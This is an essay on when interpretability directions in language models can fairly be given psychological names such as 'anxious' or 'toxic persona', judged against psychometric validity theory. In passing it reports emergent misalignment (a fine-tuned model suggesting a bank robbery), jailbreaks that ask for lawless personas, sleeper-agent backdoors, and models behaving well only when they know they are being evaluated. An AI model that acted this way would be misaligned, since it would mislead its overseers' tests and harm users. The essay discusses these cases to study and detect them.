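# When do directions in activation space deserve psychological names?

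## What is a direction in activation space, and how does it get a name?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers study what those numbers encode and how they affect what the model writes. Since about 2023, they have identified many directions in the space of these numbers that are associated with human traits and moods, and given them psychological names such as "sycophancy", "toxic persona" or "desperate". Whether a direction deserves such a name is a question about measurement, much like whether a questionnaire measures extraversion.

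### Activations and directions

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one list of numbers per token, called the activation. The list has a fixed length (4,096 in Meta's Llama-2-7B), so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how each layer moves this point by adding two updates to a running total. One update comes from an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other comes from a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they usually look for trait directions there.

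A single coordinate in activation space usually doesn't stand for one concept, such as anxiety. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and no operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes. Researchers therefore work with directions, which combine many coordinates. A direction is an arrow from the origin whose length does not matter, so (3, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 8) are the same direction. The use of directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that an activation's distance along that direction gives the strength of the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation only in some settings, because other experiments have found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting parts of the space.

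The projection and the cosine similarity both relate an activation *h* to a direction *v*. Both start from the dot product, *h · v*, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Dividing the dot product by the length of *v* gives the projection, which is how far *h* reaches along *v*. Dividing again by the length of *h* gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a modest cosine similarity can be worth explaining.

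### An example by hand

The most common way to find a trait direction is difference-in-means. In an invented example, a model has only three numbers per activation, and a researcher runs three anxious texts and three calm ones through it.

| Text | Activation | Projection on (3, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious 1 | (4, 1, 5) | 6.4 |
| Anxious 2 | (6, 3, 3) | 6.0 |
| Anxious 3 | (5, 2, 7) | 8.6 |
| Calm 1 | (1, 3, 1) | 1.4 |
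| Calm 2 | (3, 1, 0) | 1.8 |
| Calm 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 2.8 |

The anxious activations average (5, 2, 5) and the calm ones (2, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives *v* = (3, 0, 4), an arrow of length 5. A new text has the activation (4, 5, 2). The dot product of this activation with *v* is 12 + 0 + 8 = 20, so its projection is 20 / 5 = 4. The anxious texts average 7 on this scale and the calm ones 2, so the new text is slightly on the calm side of the midpoint, 4.5. The new activation has a length of about 6.7, so its cosine with *v* is about 0.60. Another text with the activation (8, 10, 4) would have the same cosine but twice the projection, so a result can depend on which score a researcher reports.

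Now suppose that the anxious texts were all in the first person and the calm ones in the third person, and that the third coordinate tracks this grammatical difference rather than mood. A serene diary entry at (2, 2, 6) then gets a projection of 6, as high as one of the anxious texts. The direction has the wrong name, even though the arithmetic is correct. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats this as a central problem of the method because, in practice, the two sets of texts often differ in length, syntax, answer format or framing as well as in the intended concept, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences.

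A partial remedy is to find the axes along which neutral texts vary most and remove them from *v*. If neutral texts in the toy model varied mainly along the third coordinate, the cleaned direction would be (3, 0, 0), and the diary entry would drop to 2, the calm average. This works only for unwanted differences that also show up in the neutral texts.

Published versions of the recipe vary. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one that subtracts one prompt's activation from another's, and one that averages such differences over many pairs of prompts. Both read activations at the last token. When a concept has no natural opposite, researchers can instead subtract the average activation over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. "Anxious minus calm" and "anxious minus the dataset average"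 will generally be different directions, but a researcher might call either one "anxiety".

Four other tools come up constantly in this literature.

A **probe** is a predictor that researchers train on activations with known labels. A linear probe computes *w · h + b* from an activation *h* and uses the result to predict the label, so its weights *w* are a direction. Training picks the weights that make the predictions most accurate, whereas difference-in-means subtracts one group's average activation from another's. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model's later layers may never use it.

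**Principal component analysis** doesn't need labeled data. It finds the axis along which a set of vectors spreads out most, then the axis of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Because it chooses axes only by spread, they may not match any concept people have a word for.

A **sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature** is also a direction found without labels. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the weights, and the second penalty pushes most weights to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together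 they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

**Steering** uses a direction to change the model's activations rather than just measure them. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* to its activations, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, and observes how the output changes. In the toy model, adding *v* once to the calm average (2, 2, 1) gives the anxious average, (5, 2, 5). If the model's text then turned anxious, the direction would have some causal influence on the output, but that influence could come from something other than anxiety that *v* also captured.

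### Two routes to a name

On the first route, a researcher chooses a word before finding the direction. The researcher collects or generates texts that fit the word and texts that do not, then subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions to get a vector for that word.

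The weakness of this method is that it almost always produces a direction. Any two sets of texts have different average activations, so a researcher who started with a meaningless word and two arbitrary sets would also get a vector they could label. The existence of a direction for "anxious" is therefore no evidence that the name fits. That evidence has to come from testing the direction on texts that weren't used to make it.

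On the second route, researchers find an unlabelled direction first and name it after looking at what it responds to. The clearest case is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on bad examples from a narrow domain. For instance, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers took an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ranked the features by how much their activation rose after the fine-tuning. They steered with the top thousand and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers. At that stage the features were labelled only by rank.

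Feature #10 had the strongest effect, and Wang and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to name it. The web documents that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat logs, it responded to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, and most strongly to those that tell the model to adopt a lawless persona. It separated these persona prompts from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its direction was closest to words about killing and executions, and steering with it produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature, choosing "persona" because it seemed to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

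That name was chosen carefully, but "villain's dialogue" would fit much of the evidence equally well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models, traced the responsible features back to a million web documents, and found recurring stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. The rest of OpenAI's ten features include "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative". All ten were selected for their effect on behaviour, but their names came mostly from the texts that activated them, and a name like "first person narrative" gives no hint of the effect.

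Researchers name principal components the same way. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) named by hand the main axes along which hundreds of role-playing characters vary, and put question marks after some of the names to show doubt, as in "Solitary ↔ Relational?". Autoencoder features number in the millions, so another language model now often names them.

### Three claims in one word

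Whichever way it arrives, a name like "anxious" can make claims of very different strength.

(a) The direction tracks text about anxiety. It responds to passages where the vocabulary and situations of anxiety occur.

(b) The direction represents the model's general concept of anxiety, whether the anxious character is a heroine in a novel, the user, or the assistant the model is playing.

(c) The direction measures a state or disposition of the model itself that functions like anxiety, for instance by making the model check more, hedge more and avoid risk across many situations.

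The gap between (a) and (b) is wider than it looks. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of the published evidence for inner representations static word embeddings could reproduce. These are a much cruder tool, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order and context. These averages distinguished twelve emotions with scores of 0.84 to 0.88, on the same scale from chance to perfect, even though the stories' writer had been told never to name the emotions. They separated sentences about pain from matched controls about as well. Stories about grief, for example, share other words even when they leave out "grief". Barenholtz grants that language models do clearly better on several tests, and the comparison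 does not apply to experiments that change behaviour. But if a direction only picks out anxious passages about that well, it shows only (a).

Distinguishing (b) from (c) is difficult for a different reason. A direction that responds to anyone's anxiety is good evidence for (b) but, for the same reason, a poor measure of the model's own state, because a high reading might come from a frightened user or a character in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues report something close to this. Their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and do not by themselves persistently track any one party's state, including the assistant's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore interprets the strongest current evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Templeton and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction for deception,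 warning that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

Evidence for one claim is nevertheless often used to support the next. A probe result that establishes (a) is cited in a discussion of what the model represents, and a steering result is cited in a discussion of what the model is like. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues derived the detector's direction only from the difference between answering yes and answering no to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector recognised triggered behaviour with a score above 0.99. They suggested that many directions would separate triggered from untriggered inputs, because the two lie so far apart in activation space. The high score therefore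 does not establish that the direction measures the model's awareness of its own harmful behaviour, which would be claim (c). For each kind of evidence, we have to ask which of the three claims it supports.

### Who relies on the names

The answer matters in practice because AI companies already use these readings. According to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team at Google added probes to Gemini models in public use. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists emotion probes among the methods of its welfare assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, the company also scanned transcripts from the model's training for unusually active features. While the model was proposing to empty some files instead of deleting them, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing"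 responded to words like "dishonest", as a feature for text about guilt also would.

Later readings raise the same problem. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the system card for two newer Anthropic models, reports that Mythos 5 scored higher on "joy" and lower on "sadness" when the interviewer began with a greeting from the company's model welfare team. The difference might reflect the model's condition, or how conversations with friendly openings usually go. *how emotions affect llms*, from Luo Lab at Stanford, takes the emotion experiments to suggest that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" can be useful for language models.

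Some uses of a feature do not depend on its name. Wang and colleagues found that the activation of feature #10 rose substantially when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while their behavioural test still showed no misalignment. They propose using such features as an early warning and to audit training data. The warning would work just as well if the feature were known only as "#10". The name matters when someone relies on it beyond the cases already tested, for example by treating a "guilt" reading as a sign that the model recognised its own wrongdoing, and training it accordingly.

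## What do psychologists require before they name a trait?

A school counsellor who calls a student "anxious" because of a test score expects the student to behave anxiously even in situations where nobody has tried the test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out what would justify that expectation, and psychologists have been refining or disputing their answer ever since.

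### Construct validity

Some tests can be validated without a theory of what they measure. An employer can check whether a block-stacking test picks out good workers by comparing the scores with the workers' output. A teacher can check a spelling test by asking whether its words are a fair sample of the syllabus. Neither method works for anxiety, because no single observation counts as a person's true level of it and nobody can list every anxious behaviour to sample from. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl use the idea of a construct, a postulated attribute of people that the tester assumes shows in their test performance. A test has construct validity to the extent that differences in this attribute account for differences in the scores.

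Their main example is hypothetical. Scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) This shows that X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because X might instead measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting. Further findings support the anxiety interpretation. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It is almost unrelated to social class, career aims and values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

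Cronbach and Meehl call the web of such relations a nomological network, from the Greek for "law". Its laws, which can be statistical, link observations to each other (sweating before a psychology exam goes with sweating before a maths exam), constructs to observations (anxious people sweat under threat) and constructs to other constructs (anxiety goes with depression). A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve something observable. So psychologists will not know exactly what anxiety is until they know all the laws that involve it.

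When a prediction from the network fails, the fault may lie with the test, the theory or the experiment. Researchers can repair whichever part they trust least, but must then try the repaired version on new data. They also have to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on people and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second but not the first. "Sycophancy" in a language model has the same problem, because it might mean flattery, giving up a correct answer under pressure, or both.

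For a trait direction, the network would be a list of predictions the researcher writes down in advance. For an "anxious" direction, the researcher might predict that projections rise with the stakes of a task, stay the same when only the grammar changes, and correlate with more checking and hedging in the output. Without such a list, almost any pattern of results can be interpreted as anxiety afterwards.

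A label chosen by reading examples needs the same treatment. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale built to identify psychiatric patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores later turned up among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors found them unafraid of mental patients. No simple description of behaviour covers both the hunters and the actors. Clinicians who knew the scale could still have guessed all these results from a rough theory of the underlying trait, and the correct guesses about new groups supported that theory. By this standard, the villains' speeches that activate OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature only suggest a hypothesis. The name gains support when it correctly predicts how the feature responds to texts that nobody looked at while choosing the name.

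The framework also allows a measure to become better than the judgments it started from. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, and people now trust them over touch. A direction trained on human labels could in principle become a better measure than the labels in the same way, but it would also have to prove more consistent than the labels and fit into a theory of the trait.

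Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, a recent article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, proposes replacing the network with ordinary evaluation of scientific theories. Neither criticism justifies naming a trait from a single correlation.

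### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a network of laws specifies what would count as evidence but gives researchers no procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observe that every test is a "trait-method unit". A student's score on an anxiety questionnaire depends on anxiety, but also on how the student responds to questionnaires in general, such as how readily they agree with any statement. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike had noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63, which made sense only if the raters' general impression of a teacher influenced both. A researcher who measures one trait by one method cannot separate the trait from such effects.

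The remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and set out all the correlations in a table. Campbell and Fiske then check four things:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree, with a correlation reliably above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. This agreement should be higher than the correlation between different traits that different methods measure. Those pairs of scores share neither trait nor method.
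3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits that the same method measures.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are in use. If anxiety is closer to sadness than to hostility in questionnaires, it should be closer to sadness in friends' ratings too.

Agreement between methods on one trait is convergent validity. The comparisons with other traits supply discriminant validity.

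In an invented study, 200 students fill in questionnaires on anxiety and hostility, and their friends rate them on both traits. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which are correlations between repeated uses of the same measure. The bold numbers show how closely the questionnaires and the friends' ratings agree on the same trait.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Hostility, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends | Hostility, friends |
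|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | |
| Hostility, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, friends | **0.60** | 0.18 | (0.82) | |
| Hostility, friends | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.28 | (0.80) |

This matrix meets the requirements. The questionnaire and the friends' ratings correlate at 0.60 on anxiety and 0.55 on hostility, which is higher than the correlations for pairs that share only a method (0.30 and 0.28) or neither trait nor method (0.18 and 0.20). The pattern between traits is also constant, since anxiety and hostility have a mild positive correlation in every part of the table. That requirement is easy to meet with two traits because there is only one relationship between them to compare, so a real test would need at least three.

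In a second invented study the results are different.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Hostility, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends | Hostility, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | |
| Hostility, questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, friends | **0.35** | 0.22 | (0.82) | |
| Hostility, friends | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.65 | (0.80) |

The two methods still agree on each trait, at 0.35 and 0.30. With 200 students, both correlations are clearly above zero, and they are higher than the 0.22 and 0.25 for pairs that share neither trait nor method. But the anxiety questionnaire correlates at 0.70 with the hostility questionnaire, twice its correlation with the friends' ratings of anxiety. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two scores have in common, which is 49% for the two questionnaires and 12% for the two measures of anxiety. The questionnaires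 may mostly measure a readiness to complain, and the friends may mostly report how much they like the person. A paper that reported only the 0.35 and its significance level would have seemed to validate the anxiety measure.

Campbell and Fiske found that published data usually looked like the second table. In one study, interviews gave a correlation of 0.64 between people's attitudes to their father and to their boss, which on its own would suggest a general attitude to authority. But when the researchers also measured attitudes with a checklist of traits, the interview and checklist scores for attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10, so the two methods did not agree even on the attitude the theory was supposed to explain. Data on rats showed the same pattern. Scores for hunger and thirst in an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each score correlated with itself on a retest,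 while hunger scores from the wheel and from another apparatus correlated at only 0.48.

The best results came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days on 22 traits. For the four traits that stood out as most valid, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at between 0.31 and 0.46. But trainees' self-ratings for assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.46). Campbell and Fiske thought these data typical of the best that personality ratings could then offer. Measures of a trait in language models therefore don't need to agree almost perfectly to match what psychologists accept in people, but researchers do need to report whether measures of the same trait correlate more strongly than measures of different traits.

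Later statisticians tried to split scores into trait and method components with more elaborate models. Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that these models often have estimation problems and don't clearly separate traits from methods. The paper proposes a new version that keeps the logic of the original comparisons.

### The matrix for a language model

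The matrix carries over to language models with the traits unchanged and new methods in place of questionnaires and friends.

| Method | How a trait gets a score | What could make two traits agree anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading | Projection of the model's activations on the trait's direction | The same writer, template or layer behind both directions |
| Steering effect | Change in the output when the researcher adds the direction | General disruption of the text at high strengths |
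| Questionnaire answers | The model's own ratings of statements about itself | A tendency to agree, or to give the approved answer |
| Judged behaviour | Ratings of the model's output by people or another model | The judge's overall impression of the output |

Method variance can make two probes' readings correlate even when the probes share nothing but the method used to find them. Suppose a researcher finds directions for anxiety and hostility by taking emotional stories from a single writer and subtracting the average activation on encyclopedia articles. The anxiety direction is then *m* + *a* and the hostility direction is *m* + *b*, where *m* is the shared "emotional story" part. If *m* has length 2, *a* and *b* have length 1, and all three are perpendicular, both directions have length √5 and their dot product is 4, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. Across activations that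 vary equally in every direction, the two projections would also correlate at 0.8, although *a* and *b* have nothing in common. Subtracting the average across many emotions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, removes a shared part like *m*, but not features that the stories for only some of the emotions share.

Steering is harder to fit into the matrix because it gives a change after an intervention, whereas a probe or a questionnaire gives each conversation a score. Researchers can still make the same comparison using effects instead of correlations. Adding the anxiety direction should raise anxiety more than hostility, and adding the hostility direction should do the reverse. Someone still has to score the output, so steering and judged behaviour are not independent methods when the same judge scores both.

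Campbell and Fiske advise choosing methods with no prior reason to share variance and, where that is impossible, varying both the source of the data and the way of classifying it. Shared variance is easy to overlook in research on language models, because the same model may write the training stories, draft the questionnaire and grade the behaviour. Every method would then reflect that model's concept of anxiety. Researchers can check for this kind of overlap by including a trait that should be unrelated to the others, such as formality. If formality measured by one method correlates with anxiety measured by another, the methods probably share a source of variance that is neither trait.

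Researchers must also choose which cases to correlate across, in place of the 200 students. For a model, these could be conversations, characters it plays, versions of it with different training, or different models altogether. Suppose they choose conversations, some about exams and some about gardening. A probe, a questionnaire and a judge might all give higher anxiety scores to the exam conversations. That would support the claim that the direction tracks anxious text or represents the concept of anxiety, but it would reveal little about the model's disposition. To study disposition, researchers should give the same conversations to versions of a model that differ in how anxiously they behave. The versions must differ enough, because correlations shrink when a trait hardly varies in the sample.

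Two clearly different methods can be enough to show convergence in the matrix, but no number of comparisons can show that a measure is distinct from every other trait. A direction labeled "anxiety" may be distinct from hostility and still be a direction for uncertainty or first-person narration.

If a model's questionnaire answers and its projections disagree about anxiety, there are also several possible explanations. Both measures may be poor, or one may measure something else. Campbell and Fiske add that the trait may not be a single thing, and each test may be measuring tendencies specific to its format. In that case, there would be no better probe for "the model's anxiety" to find. This possibility seems especially plausible for models.

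### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists had names for two of these mistakes long before the matrix. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things are different because their names differ. Wikipedia traces the jingle fallacy to a 1904 book on mental measurement by Edward Thorndike. Truman Kelley described the jangle fallacy in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), having noticed that psychologists treated "achievement" and "intelligence" as distinct although measures of the two overlapped heavily. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes the personality psychologist Jack Block, who complained in 1995 that both errors "waste scientific time" by hiding real correspondences between findings. *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional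 Constructs*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes both as obstacles that still affect research on how people handle emotions and social situations.

In the matrix, a jingle appears as low agreement between two measures with the same name, and a jangle as high agreement between measures with different names, even across methods. "Social intelligence" is an old example of a jangle. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared its subtests with those of a general test of mental alertness. As Campbell and Fiske rearrange the data, three subtests of social intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, less than they typically correlated with the mental alertness subtests. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

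Both errors are easy to make with trait directions. Two teams may build their "anxiety" directions from different contrasts, and a reader may combine their findings as if they concerned the same thing. Or one team may call a direction "sycophancy" and another call almost the same direction "agreeableness", and each may miss what the other has found. Within one layer of one model, cosine similarity is a quick first check, but a shared component like *m* can raise the cosine of two directions whose specific parts differ. Cosine similarity can't be used between two models unless their activation spaces are matched, so researchers have to compare what activates the directions and what effects they have.

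Applying the name "anxiety" to models as well as people creates a further risk of jingle, where one name is used for two different things. If a model's probe readings, answers and behaviour agreed, that would show that they measure something in common, but not that it is what "anxiety" refers to in people.

### Does a valid test need a real trait?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that focusing on correlations misses the main question. For them, validity requires that the attribute be real and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they say more briefly that a test is valid for an attribute if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true.

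Correlations cannot settle whether a test measures a particular attribute. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, yet a bathroom scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning might correlate perfectly, because the same electrical discharge causes both, but a microphone would still not measure brightness. A network of correlations can also fit more than one attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, several other attributes would qualify. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the process by which an attribute affects test scores, instead of its relations to other attributes, which were the focus of earlier theory.

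It is reasonable to object that some of the evidence for trait directions comes from detectors that may not be measuring the trait. MacDiarmid and colleagues' detector for sleeper agents separated triggered from untriggered behaviour almost perfectly, but it might have been responding to some other consequence of the trigger.

Borsboom and colleagues would first require a researcher to say what the attribute is. If the claim is only that a direction tracks text about anxiety, the attribute exists, since texts differ in how much they concern anxiety. The researcher can then make a passage more anxious, while keeping its length, grammar and narrator the same, and see whether the projection rises. The narrator has to stay the same because, in the toy model of the previous section, changing "she" to "I" would also have raised the projection.

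The stronger claims are harder to support. If a direction measures a general concept of anxiety, something inside the model must respond to anxiety, whoever is anxious, and cause the reading. If it measures a disposition of the model, a lasting difference in how the model works must cause both its anxious behaviour and the high projections. Steering shows what happens downstream when a researcher changes the activation, whereas condition (b) concerns what normally changes the activation. Similarly, pushing up the mercury in a thermometer by hand would not show whether it responds to heat. But activations help produce the model's behaviour, while mercury does not affect the weather. A steering effect can therefore be part of the case that a relevant internal state exists, but it is not enough on its own.

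A different tradition applies validity to the interpretation and use of test scores, not to tests themselves. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support what people conclude from scores and do with them. The official US standards for educational and psychological testing define validity similarly, and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, explains that their definition joins the interpretation and use of scores in a single idea. The same interpretation can then be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Messick also uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including attributes of objects and institutions as well as people, so the term easily covers a projection from a language model.

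Messick describes two ways in which an interpretation goes wrong. A measure can leave out part of the construct, as a sycophancy direction would if its training texts contained flattery but no cases of the model abandoning a correct answer. Or it can let in something irrelevant, as a mathematics test does when its questions are so wordy that poor readers fail. He then lists six kinds of evidence. For a trait direction, they amount to the following questions:

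- Content: do the texts behind the direction cover the whole trait?
- Substance: does the model go through the processes that the interpretation assumes?
- Structure: does a single number suit the way the trait is organised?
- Generalizability: does the reading keep its meaning across topics, tasks and occasions?
- External relations: does the direction agree with other measures of the trait and stay apart from measures of other traits?
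- Consequences: what follows from using the reading, and does any harm come from a fault in the measure?

Psychologists use reliability studies, generalizability theory (which divides error among its sources) and tests of measurement invariance to help assess generalizability, and factor analysis to help assess structure.

Michael Kane turns this approach into a procedure. The researcher writes out every step from the observed performance to the final decision and looks for the weakest one. Suppose a company wants to discard training examples on which a model shows a high "sycophancy" reading. Each step in its reasoning is an assumption. The first is that the reading would be much the same if researchers had found the direction using another sample of texts. The second is that high readings go with sycophantic replies, including replies on topics absent from those texts. The third is that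 the reading reflects the model's reply rather than flattery by the user. The fourth is that removing the examples makes the trained model less sycophantic. If one of these assumptions is false, evidence for the other three does not make up for it. Kane also counts an interpretation as invalid if nobody has stated it clearly, so a bare label like "sycophancy" would be invalid even before anyone collected data.

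In practice, the two camps ask for some of the same work. Messick suggests that directly studying the processes behind test responses may provide the most illuminating evidence, and Borsboom and colleagues put this evidence first. Psychologists have mostly had to infer those processes from response times or from people thinking aloud. With a language model, researchers can record every activation and intervene on any of them, so they have less reason to stop at correlations.

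The disagreement matters in practice when a reading is useful but its name is doubtful. OpenAI's feature #10, which gives early warning of bad fine-tuning data, is an example. On Messick and Kane's view, a company could validly use it for that purpose if the link held up on new datasets. Borsboom and colleagues would say that its usefulness doesn't show whether it measures a toxic persona. Messick also thinks the values a label carries need justifying, because they affect what people do with the score. An engineer who sees "#10" rise will probably check the data, while one who sees "toxic persona" rise may conclude that the model has a bad character. The company would need separate evidence before acting on that conclusion.

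## Does the same recipe find the same direction twice?

Suppose two researchers look for the "anxious" direction in the same model. Both use difference-in-means at the same layer, but each writes their own anxious and calm prompts. If the two directions differ and rank the same conversations differently, they can't both be the anxious direction, and perhaps neither is. Psychologists check a test's reliability this way before they argue about what it measures.

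An unreliable score is also unlikely to pass any later test. Random error weakens a score's correlation with everything else, and in the standard theory of test scores, its correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. An anxiety scale with a reliability of 0.64 could correlate at no more than 0.80 even with a perfect measure of anxiety. High reliability does not prove that the name is right, though, because a direction labeled "anxious" might come out the same every time and actually represent first-person narration.

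### Thirty-six directions for "being evaluated"

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested the recipe on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Safety researchers want to detect this because tests are uninformative if a model behaves well only while being tested. They usually find a direction by difference-in-means, contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that describe ordinary use. They then measure how well the direction separates new prompts of each kind, and treat the result as a fact about the model. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that this score tended to rise with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.60. Manek (2026) found that it tended to fall with size across 11 models.

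Noël suspected that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models did. The experiment used six paragraphs that present a task as an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a certification, and six that present it as ordinary use. Matching each evaluation paragraph with each ordinary-use paragraph gave 36 pairs, all used with the same task text. Each pair produced one direction for "being evaluated" in each model, so a model's 36 directions could differ only because of the framing.

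Noël scored each direction on 400 test items from an existing dataset, labelled as testing or ordinary use. The score is the distance from chance at the layer where the direction best separates the two groups, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The table shows scores for three of the 36 directions in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The three directions share one evaluation framing, in which an oversight team watches the session live, and differ only in the description of ordinary use.

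| Ordinary use means | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlations use the logarithm of the number of parameters. A researcher who happened to choose the first description would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the third would report the opposite. Across all 36 directions, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, and the results of both published studies fall within the range.

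A correlation over four models could easily be noise, and so could the sign changes, since noise alone would produce both signs under all six evaluation framings about 83% of the time. To check, Noël split the test items into random halves and recalculated each direction's trend with model size on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after the usual correction for halving the test. Each framing therefore has a fairly stable trend, and the trends differ between framings.

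The directions show the same pattern. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. That is still far more similar than chance would produce. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all the framings, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% is specific to the description of ordinary use. By these estimates, which account for the 0.37 average, two directions should have a cosine of about 0.6 or 0.7 if their pairs have one framing in common, and only about 0.27 if they have none. The lower figure would apply to two research teams who wrote their prompts independently.

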